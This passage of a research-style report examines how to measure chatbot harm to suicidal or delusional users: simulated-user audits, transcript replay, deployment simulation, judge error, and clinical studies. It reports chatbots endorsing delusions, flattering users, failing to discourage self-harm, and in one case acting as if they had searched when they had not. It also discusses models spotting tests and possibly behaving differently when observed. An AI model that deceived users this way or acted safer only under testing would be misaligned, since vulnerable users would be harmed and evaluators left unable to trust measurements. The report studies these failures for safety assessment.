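Those shares probably do not describe ordinary use, because OpenAI tested its models on conversations it described as challenging, in which they were presumably more likely to fail. If the true share was instead 10% until September 2025 and 8% afterwards, the estimate would be 0.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 1.1 million in 2025, and the rate would have fallen only from 10% to about 9%. The published results start with GPT-4o, so the estimate applies that model's score to months before its release. It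 also assumes that rival chatbots failed equally often and improved on the same dates.

The estimated growth in exposure depends on a similar assumption, that the 0.15% figure OpenAI reported in late 2025 also held for the previous two years. The tripling of relevant conversations therefore comes only from growth in the number of chatbot users. If people became more willing to discuss suicide with chatbots over that time, the true growth was larger.

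Reports of harm barely affect the result, because the framework uses incident databases to set a minimum for the number of harmful conversations, and even the highest minimum is far below 4 million. Removing duplicates and general stories from the OECD's data left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025, which were counted as four harms. The AI Incident Database gave a minimum of two in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries that summarised large numbers of conversations or chatbot characters. Three of the 12 matching entries described safety tests.

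The framework gives a 59% probability that "mitigating" is the correct classification, a 10% probability that the rate of harm rose, and a 32% probability that the trend is too small to classify. These figures assume that errors in harm and exposure are independent. But the harm estimate is exposure multiplied by an assumed share, so any error in the number of users affects both equally and cancels out of the rate. Almost all the uncertainty about the rate comes from the assumed shares, which the calculation does not vary separately.

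"Harmful" here also describes the chatbot's reply, not what happened to the user. Four million harmful conversations could include many in which the user was no worse off, and one person could have had several of them. To measure whether the replies improved, a company would have to randomly sample real conversations about suicide from both years and have people score them by the same rule, without knowing which year each came from.

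## Testing how chatbots behave with vulnerable users

Most researchers outside AI companies can't sample real conversations about suicide or delusions, so they build tests instead. They may use another language model to play a distressed person, or they may replay conversations in which somebody came to harm. OpenAI also reruns ordinary conversations with models it has not yet released. All of these tests measure what a chatbot writes, not what happens to users afterwards.

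### Choosing a test that bears on the reported harm

Suppose reports describe people who talked to a chatbot for weeks while it agreed that they had a special mission. A relevant test would send the same version of the chatbot messages from someone with grandiose beliefs, continue long enough for agreement to build up, and score whether the replies endorse the beliefs. It would also include a comparison, such as an earlier version or a user without such beliefs, to show whether the failure is specific to that version or that kind of user. A test that asks the chatbot once for methods of suicide has no bearing on these reports, however careful it is.

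Many existing tests are poorly suited to reports of this kind. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts. They found that 68% used only single exchanges and 79% relied on pass rates, which count a slightly careless reply the same as a lethal one.

Three designs come closer to the reported harms, but their failure rates refer to different things.

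| Design | Who wrote the user's messages | Can the user react to the tested chatbot? | What the failure rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | A language model playing a role | Yes | Conversations the investigator designed |
| Transcript replay | People who reported harm | No | Selected moments in their conversations |
| Deployment simulation | Ordinary users of an earlier model | No | Approximately, ordinary use |

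### Simulated users: the SIM-VAIL audit

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, published a broad audit with simulated users in *Nature Medicine* in August. They call it SIM-VAIL, after "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops", in which replies that would suit most people make a particular person's problem worse. Reassurance, for example, can feed obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). The audit had four steps:

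1. **Profiles.** Three psychiatrists combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as validation of a belief, help with a risky plan or emotional dependence on the chatbot. This gave 30 profiles.
2. **Conversations.** Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user. Its instructions were to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a concerning reply, without asking outright for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. A conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed.
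3. **Repetition.** Each profile talked to nine chatbots three times, making 810 conversations.
4. **Scoring.** Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read each conversation and rated 13 mental-health risks from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rated every exchange separately.

Scores for concerning behaviour were highest with users who had psychosis or mania and lowest with those who had OCD. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally scored lower than older ones from the same company, except for the Grok models. Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis.

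Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the same six kinds of request with a psychologically healthy simulated user. The chatbots' scores were significantly lower, so the requests alone do not explain the failures. This comparison works like a negative control in the analysis of reports.

They also tested whether one bad reply leads to others. In 482 conversations, they replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a safer one, then continued both versions. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower in the version with the safer reply. This is good evidence that a bad reply makes later replies worse within a simulated conversation, though the effect was small on a ten-point scale.

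The clinical validation is weaker than the paper's title implies. Twenty-seven doctors rated a sample of 375 exchanges. The correlation between a doctor's ratings and the automated judge's was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two doctors. The judge was therefore about as reliable as a single doctor, which is not very reliable. Only ten of the doctors gave a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. The judge agreed more closely (0.73, where 1 is perfect) with a psychiatrist who scored a third of the full conversations, but that psychiatrist was an author who had helped write the profiles.

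The doctors found 80% of the simulated users' messages at least broadly plausible and only 1% clearly artificial. But they saw one exchange at a time, and a conversation can be unrealistic even if every message looks genuine. Real users also don't usually try to make a chatbot fail. At least 482 of the 720 conversations with chatbots other than Claude Sonnet 4.5 included a reply that scored 7 or more, but this does not show that two-thirds of vulnerable people's conversations do.

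Claude's first place should be treated with some caution because Claude models played the users and judged the replies. When GPT-5 took over both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 1.02 to 1.90. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that this is still below GPT-5's 3.02, but GPT-5's score came from the original user and judge, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The judge probably matters less than the simulated user, because when GPT-5.2 rescored the original conversations, its scores correlated at 0.91 with Claude Opus 4.5's.

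Better simulated users may improve these tests. In *SimAI* (2026), 30 mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated patients, which tests realism over a whole conversation. They rated the new method's patients as more authentic than those from older methods. The same system exposed safety failures in long conversations with vulnerable users.

### Transcript replay: DelusionEval

Transcript replay uses messages from real people. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, took conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, and tested newer and older models on them:

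1. They cut the conversations into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages.
2. For each of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, they chose up to 50 windows in which the original chatbot had clearly shown the behaviour. This produced 589 different conversation histories.
3. At each of the user's messages, they gave the model under test the original conversation up to that point and collected one reply. They then went back to the original conversation for the next test, so the model never saw its own earlier replies.
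4. GPT-5.1 scored each reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour in question, and a cutoff turned the score into a yes or a no.

The results for three OpenAI models show that newer is not always safer.

| Share of replies | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four delusion-linked behaviours | 32.3% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Endorses a delusion | 18.5% | 36.7% | 1.2% |
| Uses metaphysical themes | 65.0% | 80.6% | 41.1% |
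| Discourages self-harm | 16.6% | 30.0% | 70.0% |

The first row averages the two below it with scores for misrepresenting the chatbot's sentience and for misrepresenting its abilities. GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion, and about two-thirds of its remaining score comes from metaphysical themes. An analyst with reports of endorsed delusions should therefore use the second row, where the improvement since GPT-4o is much larger. Progress also varied between companies. In the same test, Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed a delusion in 12.3% of replies and Grok 4.20 in 62.3%.

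The definition of failure matters just as much for self-harm. GPT-5.4 never helped with self-harm in the histories chosen to test for that, which is the result to compare with a lawsuit alleging that a chatbot gave instructions. But it failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies when the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, and this is the relevant result for a complaint that a chatbot left suicidal talk unchallenged.

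The rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose to 41.1% when the model also received the 350 messages before the window. The two figures do not come from the same set of histories, because many windows had fewer than 350 earlier messages and were excluded. All the histories for this behaviour came from six people, so a few long conversations could account for some of the rise. But Moore and colleagues found a similar pattern more generally. After adjusting for how often a behaviour had already occurred in the conversation, each extra 100 messages was associated with about four percentage points more delusion-linked behaviour and four points less discouragement of harm.

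Replay can exaggerate a model's failures because the model has to continue a conversation in which an earlier chatbot has already declared its love or confirmed a conspiracy. The model might never have reached that point on its own. Replay can also understate failures because it leaves out the product's memory and hidden instructions. Even GPT-4o behaved better when rerun than the chatbots had in the original conversations. The user's messages are also fixed, so replay can't test whether a better reply would have calmed the person down.

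The number of windows per person ranged from 3 to 99. Leaving out any one person did not reverse the main comparisons between models, including the ranking of the three OpenAI models for delusion-linked behaviour. The percentages apply only to moments that the researchers chose because a chatbot had behaved badly.

### Deployment simulation: rerunning ordinary conversations

A company with access to its users' conversations can test a new model on typical ones instead of picking difficult ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI draws a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then count how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion. OpenAI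 uses these rates to forecast how the model will behave after release, and can check the forecast by having the same graders score real conversations with the released model.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to forecast misbehaviour by GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The first two forecasts were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes, but they had revised the method after the model's release.

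They compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of difficult prompts that made earlier models fail. Among types of prohibited content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). The gap narrowed when smaller changes were included, with the simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

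Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. The simplest forecast is that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories but did no better on the average score that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. It did worst on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The largest errors arose mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real product, rather than because people had started using ChatGPT differently.

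The simulation also did worse than the simple forecast in all three categories closest to the reported harms.

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforces delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encourages emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

Emotional reliance was forecast to fall from the previous model's rate, but it more than doubled. The 92% figure does not cover this category or the one for delusions, because Williams and colleagues made the comparison with difficult prompts for nine other types of content. The figure is therefore poor evidence that the method can predict changes in the behaviours most often blamed for delusions.

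Even a perfect forecast would predict how many replies are bad, not how many people are harmed. A rate of 5.2 per 100,000 means graders flagged about one reply in 19,000 for reinforcing a delusion, mania or paranoia.

The sample also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attachments, and people who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It covered only the "Thinking" versions of each model, which reason before replying. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of this size.

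Outside researchers can try the same method with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more often, compared with 50% for guessing.

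### Converting a test failure rate into a rate in ordinary use

SIM-VAIL and DelusionEval focus on situations where chatbots are likely to fail, so the failure rates they find are much higher than the rate across all conversations. The same is true of the OpenAI test results behind the self-harm estimate for 2024 and 2025. OpenAI warned in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that such error rates do not represent average use.

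Yu and colleagues recommend multiplying the failure rate by how common such prompts are:

rate in ordinary use ≈ failure rate on the test prompts × share of real messages of that kind

For example, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 1.3% of OpenAI's difficult self-harm prompts. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.65 unsafe replies per 100,000 messages.

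The rates that Williams and colleagues measured after each release make it possible to check this method for four models.

| Model | Failures on difficult self-harm prompts | Converted rate per 100,000 | Measured rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.1% | 2.55 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.2% | 3.60 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 2.35 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 0.65 | 3.7 |

The converted rate is always too low, by a factor of 1.5 to 5.7. This is surprising, because prompts chosen for their difficulty should make it too high. Part of the gap may come from unsafe replies to messages that show no clear sign of suicidal thoughts, such as a request for a story, and part may come from false alarms by the graders. The 0.05% estimate is also uncertain and covers all ChatGPT use, whereas the measured rates are for Thinking models only.

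A fixed correction factor would not solve the problem. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, failures on the difficult prompts fell by 72%, while the measured rate in ordinary use fell by only 26%. A company that reported only the first figure would overstate the improvement in ordinary use.

A better conversion would treat easy and difficult messages separately. Suppose a tenth of suicidal messages are as difficult as the test prompts, and the chatbot fails on 9% of those but only 0.5% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is then 0.1 × 9% + 0.9 × 0.5%, or 1.35%. Using 9% for all suicidal messages would overstate the problem almost sevenfold. Finding out how many messages are difficult requires a random sample of real ones, which outsiders seldom have.

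The total number of bad replies also depends on how many people use the product. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on scenarios involving American teenagers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies in 12.5% of the suicide-attempt scenarios, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference came from the researchers' assumption that ChatGPT reaches 59% of the relevant teenagers and Claude reaches 3%.

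### Errors by the automated judge

All three designs depend on a language model to recognise bad replies. Its errors affect the measured rate in a predictable way:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Sensitivity is the share of bad replies that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it correctly leaves alone.

*Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge based on GPT-5 on 100 clinician-written conversations between a user and an AI therapist. The judge caught 17 of the 23 conversations in which the therapist mishandled self-harm, a sensitivity of 74%, and raised no false alarms. If a judge with the same error rates flagged 10% of conversations in another test, the true rate would be about 13.5%.

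However, 100 conversations are too few to rule out false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for specificity extended down to 95%. At that specificity, a measured rate of 10% would imply a true rate of about 7%.

False alarms matter far more when the judge is used on ordinary conversations, because nearly all the replies are acceptable. Suppose 3 replies in 100,000 are unsafe, and the judge catches 74% of them but also flags one acceptable reply in 10,000. It will flag about 12 replies per 100,000, and about 10 of those will be false alarms. If the rate of unsafe replies halved, the judge would still flag about 11, so the improvement would be hard to detect.

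The judge in DelusionEval agreed with the majority of human coders on about 80% of items (kappa 0.51). Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies to distressed users were acceptable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. An investigator can estimate the judge's errors by having several clinicians score random samples of the replies it flagged and the replies it did not. Doing this for each model is important because a judge misled by one chatbot's warm or cautious style will rank the models wrongly.

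### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. If a chatbot were more careful in tests than in ordinary use, a test could make it look safer than it is.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real or as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests and 5.4% of real conversations as tests. Rates for simulated deployments were close to the rate for real conversations. The conventional tests were mostly mathematics questions, programming tasks and scenarios designed to elicit deception, and GPT-5.2 relied on obvious features such as an exam-style question. A test message written as if by a lonely person at night would probably be harder to identify as a test.

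Weilnhammer and colleagues found no sign in any conversation that a chatbot recognised the SIM-VAIL audit. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model can detect that a prompt is artificial without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six openly available models, and a simple classifier could use that activity to distinguish test prompts from real ones better than chance in every model. DelusionEval may also contain clues that it is a test, since its anonymisation software replaced names with invented full names, some with professional titles that look odd in a casual chat.

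Recognising a test does not necessarily change how a model behaves. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises mixed results. In one experiment, researchers altered models' internal awareness of being tested, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed by different amounts and in different directions. In another, adding or removing written remarks about being tested had little effect on the answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which compliance differed by more than 1% in only five.

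None of these experiments concerned delusional or suicidal users, so an investigator should check whether the realism of the conversations affects the results of their own test. One way is to have a separate model rate how artificial each conversation looks, then compare the chatbot's failure rates in the most and least realistic conversations. If it fails more often in the realistic ones, the overall result probably understates how often it fails in real use.

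### Conversations that are too short

Reported delusions often develop over weeks, but SIM-VAIL stops after ten exchanges and the main DelusionEval test uses 20 messages. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three openly available models in longer conversations. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing a harmful request, and a separate classifier labelled each reply as safe or unsafe.

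| Position in the conversation | Safe replies, across models and requests |
|---|---|
| First reply | 85% to 100% |
| 11th message after the opening request | 38% to 61% |
| 101st message after the opening request | 15% to 44% |

A test that stopped after the first reply would have rated all three models as fairly safe. However, one request was for specialised medical advice and the other was about building weapons. The insistent user in the study is also not typical of someone with a delusion. The study supports using long conversations in tests, but its percentages do not apply to reports of delusions.

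Companies can report more favorable results. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, while Moore and colleagues later found a 41.1% failure rate for GPT-5.4. These results do not necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's accompanying chart concerned requests for instructions, which a chatbot can refuse without actively discouraging self-harm.

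### The tested model and the released product

Most researchers send messages through an application programming interface (API), which software developers use to reach a model directly. Ordinary users use an app or website, which may add hidden instructions, safety filters and memories of earlier conversations.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) compared replies from ChatGPT's chat interface with replies from the API. A language model played a user with conspiracy theories, manic or psychotic ideas, or pseudoscientific theories. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand and scored the replies, then did the same through the API. They ran 14 conversations of 20 exchanges for each combination of model and interface.

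GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website. It also referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website. GPT-5 showed more harmful behaviour on the website than through the API, but the difference was smaller than for GPT-4o. The API test therefore exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5, although GPT-4o still showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5 on the website. An investigator cannot correct API results with a single adjustment, because the direction of the error depends on the model.

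Kirgis and colleagues also found that the behaviour of one API model reversed within two months, though its name had not changed. Researchers should therefore record the date of every test as well as the model's name. The website test by Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats to stop one conversation from influencing the next. This meant the test was not fully realistic, because people who use ChatGPT every day may have months of stored memories.

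ChatGPT can switch models during a conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in September 2025 that OpenAI had begun testing a system that could pass individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model (quoted in Willison, 2025). A user who selected GPT-4o that month might therefore have received some replies from GPT-5, and a report naming GPT-4o could name the wrong model for the harmful reply. OpenAI has since added "safety summaries", which carry relevant context from one sensitive conversation to another. A test that sends a single conversation directly to the model includes neither feature.

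The most direct way to check a test is to compare its results with real conversations on the same product. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) followed its tests of Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support, with an audit of 20,000 real conversations. The audit examined how users expressed suicidal thoughts and how reliably the whole system, including its separate safety filter, gave them crisis resources.

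## Trials with people and evidence from clinical records

A test can show that a chatbot endorses a delusion without showing that anyone becomes ill. The reply does harm only if it strengthens the user's belief and the stronger belief brings on an illness or makes one worse. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) warn that a reply that seems to encourage a delusion may leave the user no more deluded than a different reply would have. Contradicting the delusion instead is often ineffective. Television and radio have shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them, and chatbots might do the same.

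The best way to test whether agreeable chatbots cause delusions would be to assign people at random to an agreeable or a sceptical one and compare how many became deluded, but Mehta and colleagues consider such an experiment unethical. Researchers have instead measured milder effects in volunteers or searched the medical records of people who were already ill.

### Whether agreement makes people more certain

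*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 English-speaking adults in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The researchers screened out anyone who could not recall a suitable conflict.

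After the live conversation, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship (0.22 to 0.75). The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, up to 2.07 points for feeling in the right and 1.34 points for willingness to repair.

Because users were randomly assigned, the replies must have caused these differences, but part of the effect may have come from the non-sycophantic chatbot, which disapproved of what its users had done and may have made them less certain. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one and a challenging one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than users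 of the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. But in an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a popular chatbot's default replies raised people's confidence without bringing them closer to the truth.

Together, these experiments make it plausible that an agreeable chatbot could strengthen a false belief. But feeling too sure of oneself after a quarrel is very different from having a delusion, which a person may hold for months despite all the evidence against it.

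### Effects on well-being over several weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed people for three weeks. They assigned 1,364 American adults to one of the three chatbots, all based on GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. The chatbot groups had 12 conversations about dilemmas in which uncritical approval could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep. They excluded people who failed an attention check or finished implausibly fast.

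Users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people and did not differ in emotional well-being.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the "dose" of a behaviour. They adjusted the internal activity of an openly available model, Llama 3.1, to create five versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They enrolled 2,028 British adults, after excluding people who failed attention or engagement checks. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics.

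| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 points higher out of 100 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.8 points higher out of 100 |
| Belief that AI is really conscious | 4.9 points higher out of 100 |
| Emotional health | No difference (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations) |

The third result is the most relevant to delusions, because belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme in the Human Line Project's delusion reports. But most participants still thought that AI was not conscious, and a five-point shift does not make anyone deluded. Attachment was strongest with the moderately warm version and weaker with the warmest. This suggests that a chatbot's effects may not follow the pattern drug reviewers often look for, in which larger doses cause more harm.

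*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier trial by MIT and OpenAI, in which researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They recruited participants from an online panel and paid them $100 each, according to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Participants were 40 years old on average, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, each of which combined one mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with one type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice).

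The assigned conditions made little difference. People who discussed personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics (regression coefficient 0.03) and slightly less dependent on the chatbot (−0.06). Users of the engaging voice were less dependent than users of text (−0.11). However, Fang and colleagues adjusted this figure for time spent with the chatbot, and the engaging voice led people to spend longer (6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4), so the result is not a simple randomised comparison.

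At the end of the trial, people who had used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But participants chose how much to use it, so those who were becoming lonelier may have talked to it for longer. Loneliness decreased slightly overall, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season might explain the decrease.

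### Why these trials miss rare harm

None of the longer trials had psychosis among its main outcomes. Even if investigators had looked for it and found no cases, a trial with 1,000 participants could not have excluded a rate of about 3 in 1,000. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit of the 95% interval at about 3/*n* when no cases are found. Among ChatGPT's 850 million weekly users in December 2025, that rate would mean about 2.5 million people.

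Only people who experienced the suspect behaviour count towards *n*. In the table, the groups in the trials by Cheng et al. and Ibrahim et al. are assumed to be the same size.

| Trial | Relevant participants | Upper limit if none became psychotic |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic live chat | 400 | 7.5 per 1,000 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophantic chatbot | 341 | 8.8 per 1,000 |
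| Kirk and colleagues, two warm versions | About 800 | 3.8 per 1,000 |
| Fang and colleagues, all users | 981 | 3.1 per 1,000 |

The calculation also requires investigators to know that nobody became psychotic. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm, which people used only for technical problems. Someone who believed their delusion would have had no reason to press it. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 176 left before the end. If any of them left because of a psychotic episode, the true count was not zero.

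These limits apply only to light use. Fang and colleagues' participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the trial, and exchanged roughly 300 messages each with it. The 19 people whose chat logs Mehta and colleagues analysed averaged more than 20,000 messages. Most of them were probably recruited because they felt a chatbot had harmed them.

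A trial must be very large to detect rare harm. Suppose psychosis affects 1 in 10,000 people during a trial and the suspect chatbot doubles that rate. The trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

Small average effects are not reassuring either. If people became ill when they scored more than three standard deviations above the original average on some measure of suspicion, and a chatbot raised everybody's score by 0.2 standard deviations, the number of ill people would rise by about 90%. This assumes a bell-shaped distribution and an equal effect on everyone, but people close to psychosis might react much more strongly than the average volunteer, or not at all.

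### Searching psychiatric records

Medical records include the severely ill people whom trials miss. In October 2026, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, published a study of records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They worked in four steps:

1. They searched progress notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI-related keywords. The preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, gives "ChatGPT" and "AI" as examples.
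2. They kept only patients with a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder.
3. Two raters read the notes, discarded incidental matches and sorted the remaining 73 patients into three groups. They agreed on 86.1% of their ratings, and a third person settled the rest.
4. Reviewers checked whether the notes about AI came from the patient's first psychotic episode.

| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
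|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Neutral use, such as finding recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| Delusions about AI without recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |

The 28 cases were among 215,712 patients who received mental health care, which is 0.013%, or about one patient in 7,700. As in the Danish study mentioned earlier, the total includes people who never used a chatbot. Most of the patients also did not have psychosis, so the figure is not the share of psychotic patients affected.

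OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Bergson and colleagues say that their figure of 0.013% converges with this estimate, but they counted patients over more than three years, while OpenAI counted users in a week and individual messages. The closeness of 0.013% to 0.01% is a coincidence and does not corroborate either number.

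The 61% figure is the share of patients with recorded harm who were in a first psychotic episode, so it does not show how often chatbots harm first-episode patients. A first psychotic episode also does not mean that someone had been well before. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 in a first episode did too. The raters judged that chatbots had worsened existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

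The difference between the groups could partly reflect what clinicians record. A psychiatrist seeing someone in a first episode usually looks for a trigger, and may ask about recent behaviour in more detail than with a patient who has had schizophrenia for ten years.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases (86%) entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, though that period makes up only about 57% of the time studied. However, ChatGPT's weekly users grew about sixfold between January 2024 and December 2025, and clinicians were hearing more about the problem. The timing is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular was responsible, and Bergson and colleagues accept that their design cannot establish causation.

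The Danish study used a similar search but did not require a psychotic disorder. It covered nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Only 11 of its 38 cases were mainly about delusions, which is 0.02% of the patients and close to the Vanderbilt figure. Both studies probably missed cases, because they depend on someone mentioning a chatbot and a clinician recording it. Some patients also disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they told it, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models.

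### Reverse causation

People who are becoming ill may use a chatbot more because of their symptoms. Symptoms of psychosis can begin months before a doctor diagnoses it, so the heavy use could start after the illness began but before the diagnosis.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 chatbot users have early symptoms of psychosis. Half of those 1,000 use a chatbot heavily, compared with 10% of the other users. Within a year, doctors diagnose psychosis in 20% of those with early symptoms and 0.1% of the others, however much they use a chatbot.

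| Invented data | Users | Diagnoses within a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | 10,400 | 110 | 1.06% |
| Lighter use | 89,600 | 189 | 0.21% |

Heavy users are five times as likely to be diagnosed, even though the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Ibrahim and colleagues note the same uncertainty about surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression.

The Vanderbilt result could also reflect reverse causation, in which psychotic symptoms increase chatbot use. People in a first episode have often had no treatment for their symptoms, so the symptoms may have had longer to increase their use. But Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, think it plausible that unrecognised symptoms lead to intensive use, which then makes the symptoms worse. Finding that symptoms came first would therefore not show that the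 chatbot was harmless.

A chatbot can reinforce an illness that something else helped cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. The chatbot had appeared to support his delusions and had contradicted medical advice. His transcript is good evidence that the chatbot replied badly, but the doctors classed the episode as substance-induced.

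### How publicity reaches clinical records

Clinical records avoid some problems of public reports. They can include patients who never contacted a journalist or filed a complaint, and a clinician has usually assessed the symptoms in person.

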